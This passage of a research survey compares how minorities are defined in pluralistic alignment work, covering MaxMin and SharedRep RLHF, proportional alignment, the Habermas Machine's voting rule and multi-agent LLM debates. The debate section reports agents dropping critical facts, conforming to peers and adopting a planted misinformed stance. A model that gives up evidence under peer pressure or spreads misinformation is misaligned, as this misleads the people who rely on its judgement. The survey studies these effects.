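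Mukherjee and colleagues compared the two methods on film reviews and school mathematics problems. For the film reviews, the majority wanted short reviews, while the minority gave 70% of the weight to positive sentiment and 30% to brevity. For the mathematics problems, both groups gave 20% of the weight to a correct answer. The rest went to brevity for the majority and to elaborate, Socratic explanations for the minority. The table shows the minority's average score, where higher is better. A model trained on the true rewards scored 0.808 on reviews and 0.415 on mathematics.

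| Minority share | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, SharedRep | Mathematics, MaxMin | Mathematics, SharedRep |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

On reviews, SharedRep-RLHF is ahead at every minority share, and its lead is largest when the minority is smallest. The task suits SharedRep-RLHF because both groups value brevity. On mathematics, it is well ahead when the minority share is 10% or less, but MaxMin-RLHF is ahead at 15% and 20%. Win rates against the model trained on the true rewards show the same reversal. At 5%, SharedRep-RLHF wins 25.3% of comparisons and MaxMin-RLHF wins 4.9%, while at 20% they win 22.8% and 31.7% respectively.

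In the table, MaxMin-RLHF does better on mathematics with a 1% minority than with a 5% or 10% one, and SharedRep-RLHF gets its best mathematics score at 1%. Scarce data cannot explain these results, but some of the differences may come from chance variation between training runs.

### Influence in proportion to share

In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) start from the view that a group's influence should match its size. They point out that a reward model can reflect each group's share even when the language model trained on it does not. If 51% of raters prefer one answer and 49% prefer another, the reward model learns to score the first slightly higher. A language model that maximises reward, with no penalty for drifting from the original model, then gives the first answer every time.

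They therefore require the model to give each answer *k* with a probability *π*(*k*) of at least *αw*ₖ, where *w*ₖ is the share of people who rank *k* first and *α* is some positive number. With *α* = 1, an answer that 20% of people rank first appears in 20% of responses.

Picking a person at random and following their first choice would achieve this exactly, but comparisons of pairs do not always show how many people rank each answer first. The method instead calculates a ceiling for each answer's share, which is the percentage of people who prefer that answer to the rival that does best against it. It then gives each answer a probability proportional to its ceiling.

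In the car-free streets example, suppose the 50% who want to expand them broadly would accept exemptions as their second choice, the 30% who want exemptions prefer broad expansion to current access, and the 20% who want to keep current access prefer exemptions to broad expansion. Broad expansion and exemptions tie at 50%, and each beats current access by 80% to 20%. The ceilings are 50%, 50% and 20%. They add up to 120%, so dividing each by 1.2 gives probabilities of 41.7%, 41.7% and 16.7%. The smallest group gets slightly less than its share, and *α* is 0.83. Broad expansion and exemptions get equal weight, even though more people rank broad expansion first, because the comparisons don't record first choices.

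When one answer beats every other in a majority vote, a rule that always chooses it gives nothing to people who prefer other answers, so no rule can both be proportional and always choose the majority's answer. Kim and colleagues add a setting that moves gradually from proportionality towards the majority's choice. On rankings of 20 films by 1,297 people, the most proportional setting had an *α* of 0.49, and its choices beat a randomly chosen film 60% of the time. Standard RLHF had an *α* of 0 and won 78% of the time. In tests on a language model with three billion parameters, proportionality clearly improved for answers about favourite colours and for writing style, but only slightly for level of expertise, where *α* rose from 0.132 to 0.143.

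The guarantee applies across many responses, but a single user may see only one. Someone who asks once about car-free streets would have about a one in six chance of reading the case for current access. A summary that gave each position its share of the text would also satisfy a proportional standard, but it would show that person every position.

### When groups report strategically

All of these results assume that people report their preferences honestly. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) examines what happens if they do not. The paper starts from the Moral Machine, a project that asked millions of people online whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. In 2018, Noothigattu and colleagues proposed representing each participant by a list of weights for features of the outcomes, then averaging the lists to decide what the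 car should do.

Feffer and colleagues model a population split into a majority and a minority, whose share *α* is below one half. (This *α* is unrelated to the measure of proportionality above.) Everyone within a group has the same weights. The survival measure is the fraction of disputed cases decided as the minority prefers, and it is less than *α* even when everyone reports honestly.

Each list of weights can be pictured as an arrow, where only the direction matters. Two groups whose arrows are at right angles disagree on half of all pairs of outcomes. If the minority's share is 20%, the averaged arrow tilts away from the majority's by arctan(0.2/0.8), or 14 degrees out of 90, and the minority wins 15.6% of disputes. If the arrows are 150 degrees apart, the groups disagree on five pairs in six, and the minority wins only 6% of disputes. As in the bound for reward models, a minority of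 a given size does worse when its views are further from the majority's.

Strategic reports remove even this, because the majority can choose a report that brings the average exactly to its own true preferences, whatever the minority reports. In the right-angle example, the minority can do no better than report honestly, while the majority tilts its arrow 14.5 degrees away from the minority's, reducing the minority's 15.6% to zero. Feffer and colleagues prove that this happens in every pure strategy equilibrium, meaning every pair of reports that neither group would want to change. No such equilibrium exists when the groups are close in size and nearly opposed, for example when a 40% minority's arrow is more than about 138 degrees from the majority's.

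The result requires people to know the group sizes and the direction of the average, which paid raters seldom would. It is more relevant to a public consultation in which organised groups can see where opinion is heading. Taking the median of each weight removes an individual's incentive to exaggerate, but then the majority wins every dispute even when everyone is honest. Following a randomly chosen person gives the minority its exact share and no reason to lie, though the paper notes the objection that this leaves too much to chance. The proportional method of Kim and colleagues limits manipulation without a full lottery over people. Under it, a group with share *w* can never raise the probability of its answer above (1 + *w*)/2, which is a loose limit of 60% for a 20% group. On the film data, the average gain from manipulation was much smaller, at 0.0009 in one setting, compared with 0.061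 for standard RLHF.

### What a share threshold does to the ranking

On the mathematics task, which method scores higher depends on the group sizes the benchmark counts. If it counts only groups below 15%, the average minority score is 0.297 for SharedRep-RLHF and 0.190 for MaxMin-RLHF. If it counts only groups of at least 15%, MaxMin-RLHF leads by 0.307 to 0.274. On film reviews, SharedRep-RLHF leads under either rule.

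A cut-off can also exclude the group that needs attention. In the Tulu2-7B test, a benchmark that protected only groups smaller than a quarter of the raters would exclude the minority in the 2:1 case, even though the reward model already predicted the choices of that third of raters less accurately than a coin toss. In the dialogue test, any share threshold below one half would label the helpfulness group a minority, while the max-min rule would benefit the other group.

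Population-proportional alignment is designed to give each group's preferred answer in proportion to the group's size, so it would score badly on a benchmark that counts only small groups as minorities. If two groups want opposite answers and the benchmark measures how often the minority gets the answer it wants, the method scores 5% for a 5% group and 40% for a 40% group. If only groups below 10% count as minorities, the method would score below 10% even when it works perfectly. Dividing each score by the group's share would give the method a perfect score for both groups.

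## The Habermas Machine: one system judged by two definitions of minority

The definition of a minority can affect how a single system is judged, as well as how several are ranked. Two research teams counted different people as the minority when they assessed the Habermas Machine. One found that it gives minorities fair consideration, and the other argued that its voting rule leaves them unprotected.

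The Habermas Machine is an AI mediator from Google DeepMind that reads the opinions of a small group of people who disagree and writes a statement they should all be able to endorse. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will come to agree. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on 5,734 participants in the United Kingdom. They define the minority as those on the less common side of an agreement scale within a group of up to five. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, instead want to protect every coalition, whatever its size.

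### How the system writes a group statement

The members of a group never talk to each other. They discuss a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, entirely through the mediator:

1. Each member privately writes a short opinion.
2. A language model with 70 billion parameters, trained on statements that earlier participants rated highly, writes 16 candidate statements.
3. A smaller model reads each member's opinion and predicts how that member would rank the 16 candidates.
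4. The Schulze rule, a voting method, combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner.
5. The system repeats steps 2 to 4 until it has several winners, typically four. The members rank these themselves, and the Schulze rule picks one.
6. The members write critiques of that statement. The system uses them to produce revised statements, and the members rank those too.
7. Finally, each member chooses between the winning initial statement and the winning revised one.

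Each question takes about 15 minutes. In the three main experiments, members chose the revised statement between 64% and 68% of the time. In a separate test, they preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. These mediators were other participants with a cash incentive, so the result is weak evidence of how the system compares with professionals.

The Schulze rule compares the statements in pairs. If one statement beats every other by a majority, it wins. Sometimes no statement does. Suppose that among nine people, six prefer A to B, seven prefer B to C, and five prefer C to A. The rule then compares chains of victories, and a chain's strength is the number of people behind its narrowest victory. The chain from A through B to C has a strength of 6, while C's direct victory over A has a strength of 5, so A ranks above C. A also ranks above B, by 6 to 5, and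 wins.

Tessler and colleagues chose this rule because it prevents near-identical statements from splitting the vote, which is useful when one model writes all the candidates. The rule is also strongly majoritarian. If three members of a group of five rank the same statement first, it wins, even if the other two rank it last.

### Measuring the weight of the less common side

Before and after the session, members rated their position on each question on a seven-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Members disagreed at the start in 803 of the 1,047 rounds in the main experiments. Tessler and colleagues counted members as the minority if their initial rating was on the less common side of neutral. On average, the minority made up 29% of the group.

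To estimate how much these members influenced the text, the researchers converted every opinion and group statement into an embedding of 768 numbers. They also embedded one sentence that agreed with the proposal and one that disagreed, and gave each text a position on the line between the two. A regression modelled the group statement's position as a weighted average of the members' positions, with weights that add up to 1. The minority's weight is the sum of its members' weights. The researchers ran the regression separately for each kind of split, such as four against one, and averaged the results.

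A simplified case shows the idea. Four members have a position of 0.8 on the line and the fifth has a position of 0.2. If the minority's weight is *w*, the group statement should lie at

0.8(1 − *w*) + 0.2*w* = 0.8 − 0.6*w*.

A statement at 0.68 gives the minority a weight of 0.2, equal to its share of the group. If the revised statement is at 0.62, the weight rises to 0.3.

In the experiments, the minority's average weight in the initial statements was 0.29, the same as its share. In the revised statements it was 0.36 (standard error 0.03), about a quarter more than its share. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the initial statement appeals to the majority, the minority then criticises it, and the revision moves towards the minority.

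A text's position on the line is a rough guide to what it supports. The position had a correlation of 0.64 with members' own ratings, so it accounts for about 41% of the variation in them. A vague statement could also score well simply by taking no side. In the example above, such a text might lie at 0.5, which would give the single dissenter a weight of 0.5. Members preferred the revised statements, which is some evidence that these weren't just vaguer, although people may also endorse a statement because it commits them to little.

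The minority did less well in the members' own views. Between the start and end of the session, the majority side grew in 29% to 32% of rounds, depending on the experiment, and the minority side in 20% to 26%. If people had switched sides at random, the minority would have tended to gain, because the majority had more members to lose. In one experiment the proportion of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Tessler and colleagues found no sign that groups moved towards the majority because they had read more majority-leaning statements. Still, the system would score worse on a benchmark that counted how many people held the minority position at the end than on one that measured the position's weight in the text.

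### What a group of five does to the label

The reference population in these experiments is the small group, so the same view can be a minority position in one group and the majority position in the next. In a trial with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population, 60% initially agreed that the country should try to reduce the number of people in prison. Suppose that 60% of a country holds this view, the other 40% opposes it, and organisers draw groups of five at random. The view is on the smaller side whenever two or fewer members hold it:

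0.4⁵ + 5(0.6)(0.4⁴) + 10(0.6²)(0.4³) = 0.010 + 0.077 + 0.230 ≈ 0.32

So the national majority view is outnumbered in about 32% of groups, including the 1% in which nobody holds it. The label goes to people with the national minority view in about 60% of groups and to people with the national majority view in about 31%. The remaining 9% are unanimous and have no minority. Among the groups that do have one, the label goes to people with the national majority view about a third of the time.

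If 10% of the country holds a view, 59% of the groups will have no member who holds it. In a full group where one person holds it, that person makes up 20% of the group, twice the view's national share. The average weight of 0.36 therefore describes how the system treats people who are outnumbered in their group, and it can't be used to predict how a national minority would fare if the system mediated a national debate.

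For mediation, the small group may still be the right population for defining a minority, because someone who disagrees with four others is in the same position at the table whatever the rest of the country thinks. But this definition becomes a problem if officials want to combine many groups into a public decision. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* suggests dividing 1,000 residents into 100 virtual tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then repeating the process with clusters of ten tables. If residents were assigned at random, a view held by 60% of them would be outnumbered at about 17% of tables and tied at another 20%. A view held by 10% would be missing from 35% of tables. Larger groups make the minority label more reliable but don't eliminate the errors, and a view can also be in the minority in a region but not in the country.

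### A veto for every coalition

Chooi and colleagues count any set of people as a coalition, whether or not they are on the same side of the question, rather than assigning people to a minority in advance. A larger coalition can rule out more statements. The idea comes from the proportional veto core, which the economist Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981.

A coalition *T* in a population of *n* people blocks a statement *a* if there is a set of statements *S* such that every member of *T* prefers every statement in *S* to *a*, and

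*μ*(*S*) > 1 − |*T*|/*n*.

Here |*T*| is the number of people in the coalition, and *μ*(*S*) is the share of alternatives in *S*. The proportional veto core consists of the statements that no coalition blocks.

A coalition of 30% of the population can block a statement if its members all prefer the same set of more than 70% of the alternatives to that statement. With 100 equally weighted alternatives, the set must contain at least 71. A coalition of 60% needs to agree on only 41.

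The critical epsilon of a statement measures how far it is from the core. It is the largest amount by which any coalition clears the threshold:

*ε* = max(|*T*|/*n* + *μ*(*S*) − 1),

or zero if no coalition clears it. If the 30% coalition prefers 75 of the 100 alternatives, and no other coalition has a stronger objection, the critical epsilon is 0.30 + 0.75 − 1 = 0.05. A lower value is better.

In a group of five choosing among 16 candidate statements, a single member is a coalition of 20% and can block a statement if they prefer more than 80% of the candidates to it. This requires at least 13 candidates, so each member can block any of their three least favourite statements. If three members rank a statement first and the other two rank it last, the Schulze rule picks it. The two dissenters make up 40% of the group and prefer 15 of the 16 candidates to that statement, so the statement's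 critical epsilon is 0.40 + 0.94 − 1, or about 0.34.

The veto is much weaker when members choose among only four statements. To block a statement, one person in five would again need to prefer more than 80% of the statements to it, but they can prefer at most three of the four, or 75%. A lone dissenter therefore can't block anything, and two dissenters can block only a statement that they both rank last. A guarantee about these four statements alone would do little for the minority, so Chooi and colleagues define theirs over the much larger set of statements that the model might have written.

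They illustrate the difference with a model that writes a neutral summary 99% of the time and insults a minority 1% of the time. Suppose the Habermas Machine draws 99 neutral statements and one insulting one, and voters see no difference between the neutral ones. If 51% of voters prefer the insult, the Schulze rule selects it, because the rule treats the 99 neutral statements much like a single option. The proportional veto core excludes it, because the other 49% prefer 99% of the alternatives to the insult and need to prefer only more than 51% to block it. Even a group of 2% could block it, since that group would need to prefer more than 98%.

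### How the voting rules scored

A simple procedure can find a statement in the core. It draws some statements, then repeatedly picks a person at random and removes that person's least favourite of those left, until one remains. Members of a 30% coalition will make about 30% of the removals. If they all prefer the same 75% of the statements to statement *a*, they won't remove any of that 75% before *a* is gone. The other 25%, which includes *a*, is too few to cover their share of the removals, so *a* must be removed.

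Chooi and colleagues prove that a procedure of this kind works with an unlimited supply of statements, however large the population. By their formula, the procedure needs nearly 10,800 statements for a 95% chance of a critical epsilon no higher than 0.1. About 30 statements give a 95% chance of including at least one good one, but identifying it is harder.

The experiments used synthetic preferences. The researchers drew 100 fictional personas at a time from a set based on US census data. The language model gpt-5-mini wrote one statement for each persona, then ranked all 100 statements as each persona would. The researchers gave each voting rule only 20 of the personas and 20 of the statements, then calculated the critical epsilon of its choice from all 100 personas and all 100 statements. They did this for six topics, with up to 40 runs per topic.

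They compared the following rules:

- Veto by consumption, like the procedure above, always picks a statement from the core of the sample it sees.
- The Borda count gives statements points according to their place in each ranking.
- Instant runoff repeatedly eliminates the statement with the fewest first choices.
- Plurality picks the statement with the most first choices.

They also asked a GPT model to write new statements, with varying amounts of information. The table shows the average critical epsilon. The column for conservative voters comes from a test in which all 100 personas were conservative.

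| Method | Abortion | Mean of six topics | Abortion, conservative voters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Veto by consumption | 0.0008 | 0.0005 | 0.0013 |
| Borda count | 0.0075 | 0.0026 | not reported |
| Schulze | 0.0108 | 0.0047 | not reported |
| Instant runoff | 0.0203 | 0.0128 | not reported |
| Plurality | 0.0865 | 0.0337 | not reported |
| GPT, topic only | 0.0103 | 0.0101 | 0.2775 |
| GPT with 20 statements | 0.0055 | 0.0131 | 0.2313 |
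| GPT with statements and rankings | 0.0030 | 0.0054 | 0.1980 |
| GPT with persona descriptions | 0.0030 | 0.0056 | 0.1065 |
| Random statement | 0.0609 | 0.0180 | 0.1751 |

The average for Schulze is roughly ten times that of veto by consumption but still small, perhaps partly because the prompt asked every persona for a "bridging statement" that looked for common ground. With so few extreme statements to choose from, even a random choice scored 0.018 on average. Plurality did worse than random choice, probably because a statement can get the most first choices while many other people dislike it.

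Averages can also hide a failed guarantee. On abortion, the 99th percentile of the critical epsilon was 0.14 for Schulze and 0.016 for veto by consumption. With about 40 runs, this percentile is close to the worst result. A critical epsilon of 0.14 could mean, for example, that 40% of the voters preferred the same 74 statements to the winner. The Borda count had the same 99th percentile as Schulze on this topic, despite its better average.

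Chooi and colleagues conclude that the GPT methods produce smaller critical epsilons than many standard rules, including Schulze. All four GPT methods did so on abortion, but Schulze scored better than all of them on four of the other five topics. With conservative voters on abortion, three of the four scored worse than a random statement. Descriptions of the voters helped, but the average critical epsilon was still about 80 times that of veto by consumption. The researchers suspect that developers train these models to suit the general population, so the models' compromises don't suit a group that leans strongly one way.

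The preferences all came from one language model, whose personas may disagree more predictably than people do. When the researchers had the model reason for longer, its new rankings correlated at about 0.80 with the originals, so some of the detail is noise. They also applied the voting rules to real rankings, including those of participants in the Habermas Machine experiments, and found the same order from Borda to plurality. This supports the order of the rules more than the particular numbers.

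### An average influence and a guarantee for every case

The two verdicts on the Habermas Machine are compatible, because a minority can have proportional influence on average and still have none in some groups. Suppose ten groups each have one dissenter among five members. If the dissenter has a weight of 0.22 in nine groups and zero in the tenth, the average is about 0.2, which matches the dissenters' share. The tenth group's statement might be the one that insults its dissenter. Chooi and colleagues object to the 2024 result because it holds only on average across the experiments.

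Their own experiments don't show that the complete system fails minorities, though. They tested the Schulze rule without the critique and revision stage, and in the 2024 experiments the minority's weight rose above its share only after that stage. The two teams also measured different things, since the regression measures a statement's position, while the critical epsilon depends on how people rank it. A dissenter might rank a statement highly because it is fair to both sides, even if its position is close to the majority's.

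A high critical epsilon does not necessarily mean that a minority has lost out, either, because the objecting coalition can include most or all of the population. If everyone prefers the same 28 of 100 statements to the chosen one, the critical epsilon is 0.28. The GPT model's score of 0.2775 with conservative voters may well reflect objections from a large part of that electorate. To use the measure as a test of minority protection, a benchmark would have to report who belongs to the coalition with the strongest objection. For the Habermas Machine, researchers could use the participants' publicly available rankings to check how often that coalition matches the less common side of the agreement scale.

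The voting rule would be fairly easy to change. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, by several of the system's developers, notes that a different aggregation rule could amplify minority voices. Chooi and colleagues suggest using a rule that always picks from the proportional veto core, or excluding statements outside the core before applying another rule. Either change would still rely on the model that predicts members' rankings. If the model misjudges which statements a dissenter likes least, that person's veto will block the wrong ones.

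Neither approach considers how much the outcome affects each member. In *A fair Habermas machine should account for unequal stakes*, Spang and Coeckelbergh call for taking this into account.

### Who decides which statements are possible

A coalition's veto power depends on the share of alternatives it prefers, and therefore on where the alternatives come from. In the example of the insult, the result depends mostly on the 1% probability. Let *q* be the share of insulting statements and *m* the minority's share of the population, and suppose everyone else prefers the insults. The minority prefers a share 1 − *q* of the alternatives, and this share must exceed 1 − *m* for it to block the insults, so it can block them only if *q* is less than *m*. If *q* is greater than *m*, the majority can block all the neutral statements. With a 30% minority and a model that writes insults half the time,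 the proportional veto core would contain only insults.

Chooi and colleagues accept that the distribution must be broadly acceptable to the voters. They suggest drawing statements from a base model, which has not yet been trained to act as an assistant and may be more politically moderate, or from a model trained for the purpose. In their experiments, they instead draw a random voter and have a model write from that person's perspective. They also point out that conventional voting rules do not avoid choosing a distribution, because a rule that treats all alternatives alike gives each one equal weight.

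This is a reasonable reply, but a distribution based on the voters doesn't guarantee a compromise. Suppose 70% of people write statements for a policy, 30% write statements against it, and everyone prefers all the statements on their own side. To block a statement, the majority must agree that more than 30% of the alternatives are better, while the minority must agree that more than 70% are. The majority prefers its own 70% to every statement against the policy, so it can block all of those. The minority's own statements make up only 30% of the alternatives, so it can block only some of the statements for the policy. If its members agree on which of those are worst, they can block roughly the worst 43%, because they rank each of these below all their own statements and more than four sevenths of the other side's. The minority still loses the decision, but it avoids the harshest versions of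 the policy.

The distribution can also reflect intensity. Chooi and colleagues consider giving each person one unit of value to divide among the statements, and weighting each statement by the average value it receives. A coalition can then block a statement only if its share of the people exceeds the statement's share of the total value, so a coalition of 40% or less cannot block a statement worth 40% of the total. Giving everyone the same total stipulates how one person's values compare with another's, as does the scale that sets everyone's best outcome to 1 and their worst to 0.

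### Clusters on Polis

Polis is an online platform where people submit short statements and vote on each other's. The software clusters people who vote in similar ways, then highlights statements with high approval in every cluster. Remesh, another platform for large consultations, uses a similar approach. A minority on these platforms is a cluster that the software has already found.

Suppose 1,000 users form clusters of 600 and 400, and 85% of each cluster approves of a proposal for narrower pavements. The other 150 people, 90 from the larger cluster and 60 from the smaller one, reject it. Even if all 150 are wheelchair users, the proposal still looks like common ground because they have no cluster of their own. Under the proportional veto core, they would count as a coalition of 15%. They could block the proposal if there were a set of more than 85% of the alternatives that they all preferred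 to it.

Polis may give more protection to a group that does have its own cluster. If 50 of the 1,000 users form a cluster and most of them disapprove of a statement, the statement no longer has high approval in every cluster. As a coalition of 5%, the same people could block it only by agreeing on more than 95% of the alternatives.

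## Debates among language-model agents: a minority counted in agents

Polis and the Habermas Machine count people's opinions, whereas a multi-agent debate uses copies of a language model as participants. The experimenter gives each copy, or agent, its own evidence or stance. The agents exchange messages for several rounds, and a score measures what remains of the evidence or stances at the end. A position's population share is the proportion of agents the experimenter assigns to it, regardless of how many people hold it outside the experiment.

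In *The Deliberative Illusion*, debating agents converged on shared stances while dropping up to 73% of the facts that mattered to the question. The paper measures convergence by stance entropy, which cannot show which stance disappeared.

### Tracing facts through three rounds

The benchmark has 710 cases that divided human readers, taken from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In one, a woman who has booked a holiday with her boyfriend asks whether she would be wrong to stop reminding him to renew his expired passport. Another 1,044 cases come from news articles, and GPT-5 wrote a yes-or-no question for each.

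GPT-5 splits each case into short factual statements, an average of 12 for Reddit and 16 for news. It marks about eight as critical, meaning that leaving one out could change how people judge the case. It then sorts the facts into four overlapping sets, none of which contains every fact. Each agent receives one set and a stance, yes or no, and writes an opening post. It then reads other agents' posts and rewrites its own in each of three rounds. The paper does not give the number of agents, but the passport case includes an "Agent #6", so some agents must have shared a set.

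After each round, GPT-5 lists the facts in every post. Two scores then use the Jaccard index, the same measure of overlap that DeliberationBank's researchers applied to their two minority groups:

- **System retention** compares all the facts the agents started with and all the facts that still appear in at least one post. Since the four sets together cover every fact, this is simply the share of facts that somebody still mentions.
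- **Agent retention** compares each agent's starting facts with those in its own latest post, then averages over the agents.

Agent retention also falls when an agent adds a new fact. Agent #6 started with six facts, and after two rounds its post contained two of them and one new fact. It had kept a third of its original facts but scored 2/7, or 28.6%, because the new fact also counts in the denominator. If it had kept all six and added six more, it would have scored only 50%. System retention is therefore a better measure of what is lost in a debate.

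The table shows how much of the critical information remained after three rounds when every agent could read every post.

| Model | System, Reddit | System, news | Agent, Reddit | Agent, news |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 46.5% | 32.2% | 18.3% | 14.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 76.7% | 64.8% | 34.3% | 28.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 78.3% | 71.5% | 38.8% | 34.9% |

The 73% loss occurred when GPT-4.1 agents discussed the news in a chain, where each could read only its neighbours' posts. Most of the loss seems to come from the exchange between agents. GPT-4.1 agents that rewrote their posts three times without reading anyone else's lost 19 percentage points of the critical news facts, compared with 68 points in a full discussion. The "critical" label is only moderately reliable, though. Human annotators asked to pick the critical fact from a pair agreed with GPT-5 77% of the time, compared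 with the 50% expected from guessing.

Telling the agents to be stubborn kept their stances much further apart but made little difference to the facts they retained. The two agents with a minority position could therefore still hold it at the end of a debate but have lost most of the evidence for it.

### An 8–2 split and a 2–8 split look the same

Stance entropy measures how evenly the agents are divided. If *p*(*s*) is the share of agents that take stance *s*, then

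*H* = −Σ *p*(*s*) log *p*(*s*).

Entropy, calculated with base-2 logarithms, is 1 for an even split between yes and no and 0 for a unanimous group. In the GPT-4.1 debates, entropy fell steadily from round to round.

If eight agents start with yes and two with no, the entropy of their answers is −0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 = 0.72. If the debate ends with two for yes and eight for no, the minority position has won, but the entropy is still 0.72 because the two terms swap places.

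| What happens | Final split, yes–no | Entropy | Yes agents that stay | No agents that stay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody moves | 8–2 | 0.72 | 8 of 8 | 2 of 2 |
| Two agents on each side switch | 8–2 | 0.72 | 6 of 8 | 0 of 2 |
| Six yes agents switch | 2–8 | 0.72 | 2 of 8 | 2 of 2 |
| Both no agents switch | 10–0 | 0 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 2 |
| All the yes agents switch | 0–10 | 0 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 2 |

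The last two columns track each initial stance separately and distinguish all five outcomes. In the second row, the position keeps its share but loses both of its original holders, which even a count of the final stances would not show.

The difference matters in one of the paper's experiments. The researchers gave one agent false information and the stance opposite to everyone else's. In some conditions, up to 82% of the other agents moved towards its stance. If all of them had done so, entropy would have been zero, the same as if the lone agent had given in. This would count as a minority victory if the minority is defined by number of agents, and a benchmark that rewarded such victories would reward the spread of misinformation.

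Other researchers track each side separately. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) used logic problems and grouped agents by whether they began in the majority and whether they were right. Agents in a correct majority almost never ended up wrong, and agents in the minority were better at keeping a correct answer than at correcting a wrong one. In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), agents playing Republicans consistently moved towards the Democrats' positions, while those playing Democrats stayed close to where they started. Entropy could measure how far the two sides converged, but it could not show which side had moved.

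Even separate tracking needs two controls. One is to run each case again with the stances swapped, so that eight agents start with "no" and two with "yes". In *The Deliberative Illusion*, the final majority matched the underlying model's own answer in 59% to 76% of cases, depending on the model and on which agents could read which others. If "no" wins from both starting points, the model's default is a more likely explanation for the result than the number of agents on each side.

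The other control is to let agents reconsider without hearing from their peers. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) did this with groups of five GPT-4o agents on exam questions they had disagreed on. Of 5,200 answers, only 3,277 were stable when the agents reflected again alone. Without this control, a benchmark would count many changes as effects of group pressure when they would have happened anyway.

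### Adding one more dissenting agent

Experimenters can easily change how many agents dissent, but the effect depends heavily on the model. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025) placed one agent among six others. When the largest group sharing an opinion shrank from six agents to three, Llama3-70B's conformity rate fell from 69.9% to 32.6%. In another version of the test, a single dissenter among the six raised Qwen2-72B's conformity rate from 30.0% to 39.9%.

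Unlike those questions, the 78 moral dilemmas in *Beyond Sycophancy* (Wang and Koch, 2026) have no correct answers. An agent answered a dilemma, read arguments from three peers and answered again. When one peer supported its first answer and two opposed it, the five more capable models became more confident in that answer on average, and the two less capable ones became less confident. When all three peers opposed it, the more capable models gave up their first answer in 41.5% of trials and the less capable ones in 91.5%.

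Wang and Koch describe an agent with one supporter and two opponents among its three peers as facing majority opposition. That is true among the peers, but if the agent itself counts, the group of four is split evenly and neither side is a minority. The agent is in a minority of the whole group only when all three peers oppose it. The claim that capable models resist a majority therefore depends on whether the agent is counted.

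Dissenters' group membership can matter as well as their number. In Solomon Asch's experiments on people, one ally who gave the correct answer cut conformity from about 32% to 5.5%. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) describes a similar test on 12 models, with labels, some as simple as "Blue" and "Green", that placed each peer in the model's own group or another one. Against a wrong majority from its own group, a model conformed 16.7% of the time. A correct ally from the same group left this almost unchanged, at 16.4%, while one from the other group raised it to 21.4%.

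### Whether the agents disagreed in the first place

A loss of diversity in a debate means little if the agents barely differed at the start. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) examines 1,980 runs with five agents each, on 12 topics that real citizens' assemblies had discussed. The agents completed the same surveys as the assembly members, and the paper measures diversity as the average distance between two participants' answers. Among people, this distance fell from 18.8 to 17.6. Among agents without assigned viewpoints, it started at about 6.5 and rose slightly when they deliberated. Flechtner warns that apparent agreement among such agents may only align positions "that were never meaningfully apart".

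This objection applies less directly to *The Deliberative Illusion*, which assigns agents opposing stances. Human annotators found that the agents' posts expressed the assigned stance 98% of the time, although the agents opposed each other only because the prompt told them to.

Flechtner also tested assigned viewpoints in a pilot of 60 runs. For each of three topics, the pilot sorted assembly members into five clusters by their survey answers, turned each cluster into a written persona, and gave each persona to one agent. Starting diversity rose to 27.7, well above the human level, so these agents expressed distinct positions. But the agents came to agree more only about the considerations behind policies, whereas assembly members came to agree more about the policies themselves and, to a lesser extent, the considerations.

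The personas also changed the population shares. On Swiss healthcare, the five clusters contained 21, 12, 11, 11 and 1 of the 56 assembly members. Each cluster got one agent, so all five had an equal 20% share of the agents, including the cluster with one person, who made up only 2% of the assembly.

A designer also has to choose whether to count agents by the position they are assigned or the one they state. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) assigned 80% of its agents a private belief against a policy and 20% a belief in favour, and told the opponents to share their thoughts "while fitting in". Conformity stayed between 55% and 65% in groups of 10 to 40. If this means about 60% of the opponents spoke in favour, then in a group of 20, roughly 10 of the 16 opponents would do so. The policy would then have 4 supporters by assigned belief and about 14 by stated position. The instruction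 to fit in probably explains much of the difference.

### Persistence without preference or stakes

The stubborn persona's prompt in *The Deliberative Illusion* describes the agent as unlikely to change its view without overwhelming evidence. This controls how long the agent persists, not how strongly it prefers its position, so a minority of stubborn agents is not necessarily an intense minority. An experimenter can attach the same instruction to either stance.

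Wang and Koch show that a model can adopt an answer but abandon it when challenged. They told models that their previous answer was one the models had not in fact favoured. GPT-4o then preferred this planted answer in 90% of trials, compared with 12% to 42% for newer models. When the researchers argued for the original answer, GPT-4o kept the planted one in 26% of the cases where it had adopted it.

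The models' ratings on a seven-point scale, from strongly preferring one option to strongly preferring the other, are closer to a measure of intensity. In six of the seven models, agents whose first answers were nearer the ends of the scale held on to those answers more firmly when opposed. A benchmark could use such ratings to label intense positions, but the ratings would describe the model and its prompt and would not show that any person cares about the outcome.

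Stakes are even harder to find. In the passport case, the boyfriend could miss a trip that cost about $1,000, and the woman could end up on holiday alone. No agent represents either of them, because the agents are prompted to simulate social media users. The verdict doesn't affect the agents, so stakes can't be used to define a minority among them unless an agent stands in for someone the outcome affects.

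### Habermolt: agents that represent real users

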